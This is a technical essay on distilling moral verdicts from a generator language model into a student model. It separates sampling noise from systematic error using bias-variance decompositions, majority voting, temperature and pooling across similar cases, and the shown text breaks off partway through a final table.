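# Separating noise reduction from correction of systematic error in distilled moral judgment

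## Two kinds of error in a model's moral verdicts

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the generator. The student is usually an existing language model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on those outputs. When the outputs are moral verdicts, meaning judgments about whether someone in a described case acted wrongly, the student trains on the generator's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Some of those mistakes come and go when the generator is given the same case repeatedly, while others persist.

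A man has seen his girlfriend of three years suffer severe anxiety after tea or coffee. While he is making himself tea one day, she asks for an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to dissuade her. She gets upset because she now feels that he judges her and that she could not come to him if the anxiety followed. Was he at fault? The case comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put this case and 2,938 others to four language models. Suppose somebody gives one model the case 20 times in identical words, and it clears him in 14 answers and blames him in six. These counts are invented, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva did collect repeated answers, 15 from each model for 200 of their cases.

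The answers differ because a language model picks each word, or fragment of a word, by a weighted random draw. It computes a score for every candidate, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A candidate with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring candidate, and a high one spreads it out. Early draws constrain later ones, so a chance difference early in the answer can change whether the model finds the man guilty.

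A model's modal verdict on a case is the one it gives most often, here that the man did nothing wrong. Noise is the variation between its answers under the same wording and settings. The modal verdict is a mistake if it differs from the reference verdict, the answer treated as correct. If the reference clears the man, the six answers that blame him are noisy mistakes, and a majority vote over the twenty (a K-sample vote, with K = 20) removes them. If the reference blames him, the other 14 answers are wrong, and another thousand answers would very probably split the same way. This is systematic error, and it makes the tea case a wrong-majority case for this model.

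### The error equation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, explain the distinction with a shooting range. One team's shots land in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent, and that is bias. Another team's shots scatter widely around the centre, and that is noise. In numbers, the error of any single judgment is the bias (the average error) plus a remainder, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, that averages zero. Square that sum, average it over many judgments, and the cross term vanishes because the remainder averages zero. The result is an equation that Kahneman, talking to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called "completely trivial" and extremely important all the same:

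mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise² is the average squared remainder, called the variance. We can apply the equation to the man and the tea by scoring an answer 1 if it clears him and 0 if it blames him. The twenty answers average 0.7.

| Reference verdict | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears him (1) | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Blames him (0) | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.70 |

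With yes-or-no verdicts, the last column is the share of wrong answers, 6 in 20 or 14 in 20. The noise term is the same in both rows, and one can compute it without knowing whether the man was at fault. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a shooting target seen from the back, where the scatter of the shots is visible but the bias is not, because the bull's-eye is hidden.

In the first row, the equation gives a nonzero bias because the average of 0.7 is below 1. But the modal verdict is right, so a majority vote would remove all of the error, including the bias term. For categorical verdicts, the average is therefore a poor indicator of errors that repetition cannot remove. The modal verdict is a better one, and a wrong majority is the clearest sign of systematic error.

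Kahneman and his co-authors had groups of human judges in mind, and they divide noise further. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, carry their scheme over to radiation oncology, where doctors outline a tumour before treating it. Level noise is the difference between one doctor who consistently draws large outlines and another who draws small ones. Pattern noise lies in how particular doctors respond to particular kinds of tumour, and the two add up as squares:

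system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise has two sources, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Noise*. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how judges weigh the features of a case. Occasion noise comes from mood, weather and other circumstances at the time of the decision.

A single language model acts as one judge. It still has occasion noise, because sampling makes its repeated answers vary, so the "No Noise" that the subtitle of Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) credits to algorithms does not apply to it. Level noise and stable pattern noise, however, exist only between judges. When one model writes all the verdicts, its general severity and its habits on particular kinds of case become systematic error. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of asylum cases, allotted at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants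 and another 88%. Across the court that gap is noise, but if the first judge heard every case, that judge's severity would be a fixed bias. A student model that learns from one generator is likewise exposed to that generator's fixed biases. Lasting differences between models seem to be large. In tests by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, any two of the four models agreed on only 63.4% to 77.3% of the cases, while each model contradicted itself across three runs on just 4% to 13%.

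The effect of wording is also part of the stable error. If a model blames the man more often when the story is in the third person, the shift recurs each time the question is asked that way, so it is not random.

### Isolated and shared error

Some systematic errors affect more cases than others. For example, a model's most common verdict might be that a volunteer stole from a school by taking home unsold cakes after a fair, even though the organiser gave her permission. The same model might clear volunteers who took leftover sandwiches or flowers on the same terms. Its error about the cakes is stable when the question is repeated, but isolated because the model does not make it in similar cases.

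A shared error recurs in the same direction across a whole class of cases. The best-documented moral example is siding with whoever tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) measured this in Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, using ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from everyday requests for advice. When the model heard a conflict from each side, it sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases. Unless nobody was at fault, one of those two verdicts is wrong, and the error always favours the narrator.

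The difference matters for distillation because a student model learns from many cases at once. The wrong verdict on the cakes conflicts with the verdicts on similar cases in the training data, and those may outweigh it. If the verdicts on all the similar cases are wrong in the same way, nothing in the data corrects the error. The distinction is not sharp, however, because an error can look isolated until somebody writes similar cases and tests them. The verdict on the cakes might turn out to be one of a hundred similar errors in cases about schools.

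### What a moral verdict can be wrong about

This account of error assumes a reference verdict to compare against, which is a strong assumption for moral questions. Kahneman and his co-authors warn, as quoted by Hai-Jew (2023) in *Book review*, that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error depends on the existence of a true value. Noise can still be measured without a true value. Bias is measured against one, so a claim that a student has corrected its generator's systematic errors is only as good as the reference used to check it.

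In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compare the models' verdicts with a reference standard, while only 28 test consistency and ten check whether a verdict is at least reasonable. They think that ground truth in moral evaluation can't be established except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about cases above a certain level of complexity.

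The exception gives one usable reference, near-unanimous verdicts on clear cases. MoralChoice, a widely used benchmark, separates 587 low-ambiguity scenarios, on which there is a consensus, from 680 high-ambiguity ones. Departing from that consensus is as clearly an error as a moral verdict can be, and such errors can reveal a failure that steadiness hides. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four chosen worked examples into the prompt of their untrained model, and its verdicts became much steadier when the order of the options changed. But the model also called 32 of the 587 consensus scenarios irresolvable, up from five. Results on clear cases do not support conclusions about hard ones. A capable model probably misses few clear cases, so a student has little room to improve there, and a student that does improve may have learned nothing that helps with the man and his girlfriend's tea.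 Near-unanimity also depends on who is asked, and a group that leaves out the people a practice harms can be unanimous and wrong.

The usual reference for hard cases is a panel of experts. The smallest dataset in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, eight vignettes in medical ethics, uses one. But experts disagree with one another, which limits what a model's agreement with them can show. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report an example from a related task, rating the quality of arguments. Three experts agreed with each other at between 0.43 and 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, and a larger Gemma model agreed with each expert at between 0.45 and 0.47. By that measure the model is about as close to the experts as they are to each other, and a higher figure would be hard to interpret as better judgment.

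A vote among the experts does not settle the matter either. Suppose three experts rank three courses of action, the first A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Snoswell and colleagues raise this objection to any reference that pools the verdicts of people who disagree, because different pooling methods give different answers and we have no basis for choosing among them. An expert panel can support the claim that a student agrees with these experts, pooled in this way, more often than its generator did. Perhaps it can also show that no member of the panel would defend a particular verdict, but it cannot show that the student is right where the panel splits.

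Coherence requirements avoid the problem because they don't need a right answer. They require only that verdicts be consistent with one another, for instance that a verdict stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A common test is the flip pair, two wordings of one case that call for the same decision but reverse one irrelevant feature, such as the order of the options. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) extends the idea to ethical doctrines by having a model judge slightly different scenarios under one fixed ethical stance and checking its answers for logical contradictions. If a yes-or-no case does have a right answer and a model gives opposite verdicts on the two halves of a flip pair, one of them must be wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs therefore gets at least 10% of the verdicts wrong.

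This is only a lower bound on error, since two verdicts that agree may both be wrong. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a model write eight competing arguments on each of a set of dilemmas from classic novels, judge the arguments against each other, and learn by reinforcement from its own preferences. On the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the trained model changed its verdict with the order of the options in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3% before training. Its rate of siding with the narrator barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. On a benchmark of fables, each with a single reference moral, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the same divergence appeared in the two other variants they tried. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the original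 order flips were presumably noise, and a model that becomes more decisive will flip less often even if its judgment is no better.

Coherence tests also require a moral judgment about which features are irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the man's closing question in the tea story with a statement that he does not think he did anything wrong, and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. This could be incoherent, since he did the same things in both versions, or his certainty after upsetting his girlfriend could be evidence of how he treated her. They leave both readings open for changes of this kind, which seems right, and a flip pair built on such a change would prove very little.

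### What a higher score can mean

When a student scores above its generator on cases with a reference that everyone accepts, the score alone doesn't show whether noise or systematic error has shrunk. Suppose there are 200 such cases, and the generator's modal verdict is right on 160 and wrong on 40. If the generator gives its modal verdict nine times in ten, a single answer per case earns it 144 + 4 = 148 correct verdicts on average, or 74%. A student that always gives the generator's modal verdict gets 160 right, or 80%, although it corrects none of the 40 wrong-majority cases and loses the four correct verdicts that the generator averaged there through noise. A second student that is as noisy as the generator, but whose modal verdict is also right on 15 of those 40 cases, averages 160 as well.

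The two students score the same, but only the second has meaningfully better moral judgment than its generator. Asking each model many times and taking its majority verdict shows the difference. The generator and the first student are each right on 160 cases, while the second student is right on 175.

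## What averaging repeated verdicts does to accuracy

A majority vote over repeated answers makes a model more accurate on some cases and less accurate on others. For a yes-or-no verdict, the effect depends on the chance q that a single answer to the case matches the reference verdict. Adding answers makes the vote more likely to be right when q is above one half, because the modal verdict is then right, and more likely to be wrong when q is below one half (a wrong-majority case).

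Suppose a generator judges 100 cases whose reference verdicts nobody disputes, and let q be the probability that a single answer is correct. On 50 easy cases q is 0.95, and on 30 close cases it is 0.6. On the other 20 the generator is usually wrong, with q = 0.1. With one answer per case, it gets 47.5 + 18 + 2 = 67.5 verdicts right on average and 32.5 wrong. The two standard ways to divide those errors into a systematic part and a noisy part give different numbers.

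### Two ways to split the errors

The squared-error split is the error equation from the previous section. If an answer scores 1 when it matches the reference and 0 when it does not, the bias is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), and the two terms add up to the error rate:

(1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = (1 − q)(1 − q + q) = 1 − q

Summed over the 100 cases, the bias term comes to 21.1 errors and the variance term to 11.4.

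This split uses the average answer as its centre. Domingos argues in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the right centre depends on how we penalise mistakes. He defines a learner's main prediction as the answer that differs least, on average, from all the predictions it makes. Under squared error that is the mean, but if we count errors it is the most frequent prediction, which for a model's verdicts is the modal verdict. Domingos was describing an algorithm trained repeatedly on different data, but the algebra also applies to one model that answers the same case repeatedly.

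Let B be 1 on a wrong-majority case and 0 on any other, and let V be the chance that one answer departs from the modal verdict. If the modal verdict is right, an answer is wrong exactly when it departs, so the error rate is V. If the modal verdict is wrong, a departure lands on the right answer, because there are only two, and the error rate is 1 − V. One formula covers both:

error rate = B + (1 − 2B)V

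Variation therefore lowers accuracy where the majority is right and raises it where the majority is wrong. When Domingos grew decision trees on 30 standard datasets, the errors that variation removed on biased examples typically offset a large fraction of the errors it caused on unbiased ones.

| Cases | Errors | Squared: bias | Squared: variance | Counted: B | Counted: (1 − 2B)V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
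| 50 easy (q = 0.95) | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 30 close (q = 0.6) | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 12 |
| 20 wrong-majority (q = 0.1) | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 20 | −2 |
| All 100 | 32.5 | 21.1 | 11.4 | 20 | 12.5 |

The two splits differ most on the close cases. The generator's modal verdict is right on all 30, but the squared split gives 4.8 errors of bias there because, as in the tea case, the average score falls short of 1. On the wrong-majority cases, the squared split gives less bias than the modal split, because two stray correct answers pull the average slightly towards the reference. The totals of 21.1 and 20 are close only because these differences nearly cancel. A generator with 100 cases, all of them close, would have a squared bias of 16 and no wrong majorities.

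The squared split is valid even for verdicts. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, wanted to divide the error rate so that the variance can never be negative, and for a yes-or-no verdict with a fixed reference their terms are (1 − q)² and q(1 − q). Domingos objects that their bias is not zero even for the best possible classifier, but this matters only when the correct answer itself varies, as it would if the reference came from one expert drawn at random from a divided panel. For distillation, we want to know how many errors remain once all the variation is gone, and only the counted split gives that number, which is 20.

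Variation around a wrong modal verdict helps accuracy less when there are more than two possible verdicts. If a model can blame the man, his girlfriend or nobody, a departure from a wrong modal verdict may be the other wrong one, so Domingos's formula counts only the share of departures that are right as a benefit. The modal verdict can also be right when q is below one half, for example when the correct verdict gets 40% and two wrong ones get 30% each.

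### The jury theorem, one case at a time

The hope that repetition improves judgment goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The classical version assumes that voters choose between two options, decide independently, are equally competent and are more likely to be right than wrong (*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, 2026). Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, count repeated samples from a single model among the theorem's modern applications.

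Two of the assumptions, which rarely hold for human jurors, come almost free here. The answers come from the same model, so they are equally competent, and each run uses fresh random draws, so they are independent once the case and the wording are fixed. What can fail is the requirement that a voter be more often right than wrong. The chance that a vote of K answers (K odd) is right is

P(K) = Σ C(K, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than K/2

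where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K answers are correct. Applied to the 100 cases, it gives these average numbers of correct verdicts:

| Answers per case | 50 easy | 30 close | 20 wrong-majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 20.5 | 0.2 | 70.6 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| 101 | 50.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| Modal verdict | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

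The generator's accuracy rises 12.5 points from the top row to the bottom row, even though it falls from two right to none on the 20 cases where the majority verdict is wrong.

The vote also converges on the modal verdict faster in the wrong-majority cases than in the close ones. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the chance of a vote departing from the modal verdict is at most exp(−2K(q − ½)²). The distance from one half is 0.4 on the wrong-majority cases and 0.1 on the close ones, so the exponent is 16 times as large on the cases where voting does harm. Five answers remove nearly all of the two lucky points but add only 2.5 of the 12 available on the close cases. A small vote can therefore lower accuracy even where a large one would raise it. On a set of 50 wrong-majority cases and 50 close ones, a five-sample vote scores 34.6, compared with 35 for a single answer and 50 for the modal verdict.

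Cases like the invented ones do occur. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models check whether the work of AI agents met written criteria. One model was right more often than not on 80.2% of the criteria for coding work and wrong more often than not on the rest. A nine-answer vote lowered its overall score by 3.6 points.

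The theorem needs the chance of a right answer on each case, and Sasahara and colleagues warn that a benchmark average is not the same thing. An average of 67.5% could come from a generator with a 67.5% chance of being right on every case, or from one that is always right on 67.5% of the cases and always wrong on the rest. With enough votes, voting would remove nearly all the errors of the first generator, but it would not change the results of the second. In the example, applying the theorem to the generator's benchmark score of 67.5% predicts 80.2% accuracy for a vote of five and close to 100% for a large vote, while the true figures are 70.6% and 80%.

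Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, rederive Domingos's formula for votes by language models. The error rate of a K-sample vote is B + (1 − 2B)V, where V is now the chance that the vote departs from the modal verdict. Taking more samples drives V towards zero but does not change B. Wang and colleagues add that nobody can in general identify wrong majorities without an outside source of correct answers. A generator that gives the same verdict nine times in ten looks equally dependable whether that verdict is right (q = 0.9) or wrong (q = 0.1).

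If we ask K times and report the share of answers that clear the man, the expected squared error is (1 − q)² + q(1 − q)/K, which falls with every extra answer. This is true even when most answers are wrong. Where q = 0.1, for example, the error falls from 0.9 towards 0.81. If we report the majority verdict instead, extra answers raise the error in the same case from 0.9 towards 1.

### How training builds the vote into a student

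Distillation can move this vote out of the sampling and into the student's weights. Suppose the training data contain many answers per case, and a share f of them say that the man did nothing wrong. The usual training loss penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer. If the student gives "nothing wrong" the probability s, its average loss on the case is

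−f log s − (1 − f) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives a minimum at s = f. A student that fits the data perfectly has therefore learned the generator's answer frequencies, 14 in 20 for the man and his tea. If we sample its verdicts, it is as noisy as the generator and scores 67.5 on the 100 cases. Taking its most likely answer gives the generator's most common verdict on every case and scores 80, with one answer per case. The generator could also have scored 80, but it would have needed a great many samples.

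Developers often collect only one answer per case. A student that memorises these labels reproduces a single random draw for each case and scores 67.5 on the training cases, however we read out its answers. It can learn answer frequencies only by pooling cases it represents as similar. It then learns the group's frequencies, which may differ from those of any one case in the group.

Training on majority-vote labels builds part of the effect of voting into the student, however its verdicts are later read out. If the labels are five-sample majorities, a student that fits them perfectly gives the right answer on a close case with probability 0.68, instead of 0.6 with single-sample labels, and it scores 70.6 even when its verdicts are sampled.

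### Why temperature decides the size of the gain

The student's score depends on how we draw its answers. When the verdict is a single word, the temperature rule from the previous section turns a learned probability q for the right answer into

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

At T = 1 this is q itself, and as T approaches zero it goes to 1 or 0, whichever side of one half q is on. The same student, with the same weights, gets these scores on the 100 cases:

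| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 67.5 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 76.5 | 80 |

Sampling the generator at temperature 1 while taking the student's most likely answer makes the student appear 12.5 points more accurate, even though the two models have identical probabilities on every case. Swapping the settings makes it appear 12.5 points less accurate.

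Sampling both models at the same temperature does not remove the problem, because training can make a student more decisive at any given temperature. The student trained on five-sample votes beats its generator by 3.1 points when we sample both at temperature 1. Voting over five answers per case from each model does not remove the problem either. The generator then scores 70.6 and the student 74.4, and none of that 3.8-point gap comes from correcting systematic errors. The gap disappears only as the number of answers grows and both models approach 80.

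When a model reasons in writing before it answers, temperature affects every word, and the probability of a verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next word at each step, can therefore miss the modal verdict. For example, a model might begin from the girlfriend's feelings with probability 0.4 and then always blame the man. With probability 0.3 each, it begins from his warning or from her request, and then always clears him. Greedy decoding blames him every time, although 60% of sampled answers clear him.

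Taking the majority of repeated answers can raise accuracy considerably. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 83 competition mathematics problems. Its greedy answers were right 67.1% of the time and its sampled answers 66.0%, while the majority of 32 samples was right on 83.1% of problems. For a model that reasons at length, greedy accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for the accuracy of its majority verdict.

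### Sharpening, and what its limits prove

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why a model can improve by training on its own output. They start by observing that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model's probability towards the responses that the original model rates highest. Training on sharpened output removes the need to search for those responses each time, but it adds no knowledge that the original model lacked.

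Their theorems use the log-probability of the complete response as the rating, or self-reward. In experiments they also try the majority answer, which amounts to rating a response by the total probability of all responses that reach the same conclusion. For moral verdicts, this picks out the verdict the model gives most often. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it puts a probability of at least 1 − δ on the original model's top-rated response for all but a share ε of prompts. This definition doesn't involve reference verdicts, so a perfectly sharpened student in the running example scores 80 and makes its 20 mistakes with probability 1.

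One of their training methods draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest rating and fine-tunes on the survivors. They prove that it yields a sharpened model under two main assumptions:

- Realizability: the family of models in which training searches contains one that reproduces the filtered responses.
- Coverage: the original model produces its top response often enough to find it. They measure this by the average, over prompts, of one divided by that response's probability, and the number of samples required grows in proportion.

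A variant based on reinforcement learning also needs a margin, meaning that the top response must be more probable than any rival by some fixed factor. These conditions are mild for bare yes-or-no verdicts. The most probable verdict always has a probability of at least one half, so the coverage figure cannot exceed 2, and it is about 1.25 for the 100 cases. The margin can be thin, however, since the majority has almost no lead in a case at q = 0.51. The conditions are harder to meet for written reasoning, because any one complete response may be extremely improbable.

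Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and logic problems. They kept the most likely of 50 responses, fine-tuned two small models on the selected responses, and compared answers sampled from the fine-tuned models at temperature 1 with the original models' greedy answers. Relative to this baseline, accuracy for Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on a set of harder mathematics questions and by less than 2% on elementary ones. Sampling puts the fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, which makes the gains in single-answer accuracy more convincing. But they report the best checkpoint of each training run, and the greedy baseline is not a majority vote, so we can't tell from the results whether any wrong majority changed. Where the original model was weak, choosing among more responses sometimes reduced accuracy, because the model's own likelihood estimates were a poor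 guide.

The limits in this theory rule out less than they might seem to. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to find the original model's top responses when coverage is poor. This bound holds whether those responses are right or wrong. Huang and colleagues also remark that self-improvement cannot create information that the model does not already contain. But self-improvement can still raise accuracy, even past that of the majority verdict, because accuracy and information are different things. An adviser who is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one who is right nine times in ten, to someone who knows which one is speaking. A generator's verdicts on other cases might supply that knowledge.

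Sharpening, by definition, cannot correct a wrong majority. Whether a training run only sharpens is an empirical question, which Gkountouras and colleagues tried to answer. Their method shows a frozen copy of the model one of the model's own majority solutions, then trains the model to match that copy's word probabilities. They name two results that pure sharpening could not systematically produce: a wrong majority turned right, and correct answers to problems the model had never solved.

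On four hard benchmarks, single answers improved by 5.7 to 12.1 points, while the 32-sample vote improved by only 2.4 to 3.3 points (two problems of 83, one of 30, one of 30 and five of 198). On a fifth, easier benchmark, the vote lost one problem of 500. Most of the improvement was therefore noise reduction. The vote's improvement is some evidence of correction, as are the changes from wrong to right, which outnumbered the reverse on each hard benchmark, but the counts are small. The results also support the concern about wrong majorities. Across 1,493 observations, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common original answer was right but held less than half of the votes, and fell by 3.0 points on the 41 where a wrong answer held at least half. In a related experiment on reading charts, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports that training on the model's own majorities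 reinforced some answers that were already wrong.

Correction is possible in theory because a student does not learn its cases one by one. Dylan P. (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes, nearly all of the change in a model's answer to a prompt comes from the labels on other prompts, and less than 1% comes from the prompt's own label. The arithmetic of q treats every case as if the student had learned it alone.

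## What a student can correct by learning across cases

A student fits one set of weights to all of its training cases, so the labels on similar cases can correct an error that voting does not remove.

Suppose the volunteer with the unsold cakes is one of ten similar cases in the training data, involving cakes, sandwiches, flowers and so on. All ten volunteers had permission, and the reference verdict clears them all. The generator clears each of the other nine in 90% of its answers, but clears the volunteer with the cakes in only 10%. Its majority verdict is right on nine cases, and sampling more answers does not correct the tenth.

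Now imagine a student that cannot tell the ten cases apart and has to give them all one probability s of "nothing wrong". The training loss is smallest when s equals the generator's average frequency over the ten cases:

s = (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.82

The student's most likely verdict correctly clears all ten volunteers, while the generator's majority verdict is right about nine. Psychologists saw a similar effect when simple formulas fitted to human judges' decisions outperformed the judges. Pooling does not improve sampled answers, however. At temperature 1, the student gets 8.2 of the ten right on average, the same as the generator, so the correction shows only when majority verdicts are compared.

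If the generator instead blames all ten volunteers in 90% of its answers, s is 0.1 and the student learns that error as a rule. Pooling can also make verdicts worse when the generator is wrong about only some of the volunteers. If it wrongly blames six of the ten, s is 0.42 and the student blames all ten, including the four the generator judged correctly. Pooling works like a vote among cases, with the same threshold of one half as a vote among answers.

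Real students also memorise. Suppose a student's probability on each case is a mixture, with weight w on the group average and 1 − w on the generator's frequency for that case. It clears the volunteer with the cakes only if 0.82w + 0.1(1 − w) is above 0.5, which means w must be above about 0.56. Dylan P.'s finding about the influence of other prompts' labels suggests that pooling is strong in practice, though a student trained repeatedly on the same data can still memorise some labels.

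Pooling also removes correct exceptions. Suppose the tenth volunteer took the raffle money, with permission from an organiser who had no right to give it. The generator rightly blames her, but the labels follow the same pattern as in the cake example, so the student clears her. A single detail often decides a moral case, so this could be a serious problem. Whether the student keeps the exception depends on whether its internal representation, which comes mostly from pretraining, separates raffle money from cakes.

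When pooling corrects the cakes verdict, the correction comes from the generator's verdicts on the other nine cases. The data therefore did convey a better judgment on that case than the generator gives, although the student determined which cases to treat as alike.

### Training labels with random mistakes

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, work out when this kind of smoothing helps. They study self-distillation, where the generator and the student have the same architecture. The generator learns from labels that contain mistakes. The student then learns from a weighted mixture of the generator's predictions, with weight ξ, and the original labels, with weight 1 − ξ.

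They begin with linear regression, where each label is a linear function of the inputs plus independent random noise that averages zero. Both models use ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. In a direction of the data with strength σ², let c = λ/σ², so that c is large where the data say little. The generator recovers a share 1/(1 + c) of the true weight in that direction. Distillation multiplies the generator's weight, signal and noise together, by

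1 − ξc/(1 + c)

With c = 1 and ξ = 1, the generator recovers half of the true weight and the student recovers a quarter, so the bias grows from half the true weight to three quarters. The variance due to noise falls to a quarter of the generator's. When c is close to zero, the student's result is almost the same as the generator's. The student keeps what many examples support but loses much of what only a few support, whether it was noise or a real but rare feature.

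The best value of ξ rises with the amount of noise and can exceed 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight. Das and Sanghavi found that values above 1 worked better on several image datasets when they corrupted 30% or 50% of the labels. When the labels were clean, training on the generator's predictions alone did not help. They also prove that for some problems self-distillation cannot improve on a well-chosen penalty.

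Their theorem on classification is closer to the case of verdicts. It assumes that:

- there are two answers, equally common, and a random fraction p (below one half) of the labels for each is flipped;
- examples with different correct answers have nothing in common, while any two with the same correct answer resemble each other to the same degree;
- the supply of examples is unlimited and the penalty lies within a certain range.

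For some range of p, then, the generator is right on a fraction 1 − p of cases and the student is right on all of them. For one penalty setting, the theorem guarantees this from p = 0.375 to p = 0.461, though the true range may be wider. Below the true range, both models are right on every case, and above it, both are right on only 1 − p of them.

Solving their equations at p = 0.4 for that penalty gives the generator a probability of about 0.69 for the correct answer on correctly labelled examples and 0.47 on flipped ones, so it gets 60% right. The student's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.57, so it gets the flipped examples right too. Both models average 0.6 over all the examples, but the student's predictions are closer together, which makes it less confident on the examples the generator already had right.

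This counts as correction by the standard of majority verdicts, because the generator in the theorem makes the same mistakes every time it is asked. But the result holds only if the mistakes are random and unrelated to the content of the examples. The assumption of equal resemblance also fits morality poorly, since "nothing wrong" covers both keeping leftover flowers and refusing a kidney to a cousin.

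### Nearing the average of many generators

A related line of theory asks when a strong model can surpass a weaker one that supplied its labels, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove an inequality for a family of losses (the Bregman divergences) that includes squared error. For squared error it has the form

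student's error ≤ generator's error − disagreement + residual

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The inequality shows a gain if the disagreement exceeds the residual.

The residual depends on an imagined population of generators. Different training data or random variation in training would have produced a different generator, and many of these generators could have led to the same student. If the student's prediction equals the average over those generators, the residual is zero and the student's gain is exactly their variance. Suppose three equally likely generators give the man with the tea probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of being in the clear, and the reference judges that he is. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. A student that predicts 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of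 about 0.027 is the generators' variance, and the remaining 0.09 is their squared bias.

This variance is between generators, so moving closer to their average would correct the part of one generator's systematic error that is unique to it, but not the errors that the whole population shares.

In the example that Xu and colleagues analyse, a student trained on only one generator ends up near the average of many because it fails to copy some of that generator's behaviour. The student trains on fewer examples than there are input dimensions, so it cannot learn the generator's behaviour in directions the examples don't cover. As the student grows, the residual goes to zero while the disagreement stays positive. The example is favourable because the predictions that all the generators share shrink to nothing as the number of dimensions grows, so almost everything the student fails to copy is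 random. With a real generator, the student might equally fail to copy something true. The inequality also holds only on average over generators and students, so it may not hold for a particular pair.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning several copies of a weak model on separate parts of a dataset and averaging their predictions. Students that learned from the average had a lower test loss than students of a single copy, mainly because of lower variance. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so averaging could not remove mistakes they shared from the start. Bias accounted for much more of the loss than variance in these runs. Larger students mainly reduced the bias, which lower variance alone does not explain.

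There may also be no variance left for a student to remove. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a generator and a student that both use ridge regression, with the student trained on fresh examples labelled by the generator. The best penalty for the generator is the noise variance times the number of input dimensions per training example (0.25 with a noise variance of 1, 500 dimensions and 2,000 examples). If the generator's penalty is at or above that value, the student never outperforms the generator. If it is lower, the generator has fitted some of the noise in its training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it.

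### The error that survives the student's learning

Two generators with the same accuracy can produce very different students, depending on where their mistakes fall. Suppose there are 100 cases in ten groups of ten, and the reference verdict is "not to blame" in every case. The generator always gives the same answer to the same case, and it is wrong on 30 cases. The student learns one score per group by minimising squared error on the generator's verdicts, with 1 for "not to blame" and 0 for "to blame".

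| Where the 30 mistakes fall | Generator: correct verdicts | Generator: squared error | Student: squared error | Student: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in each of ten groups | 70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 100 |
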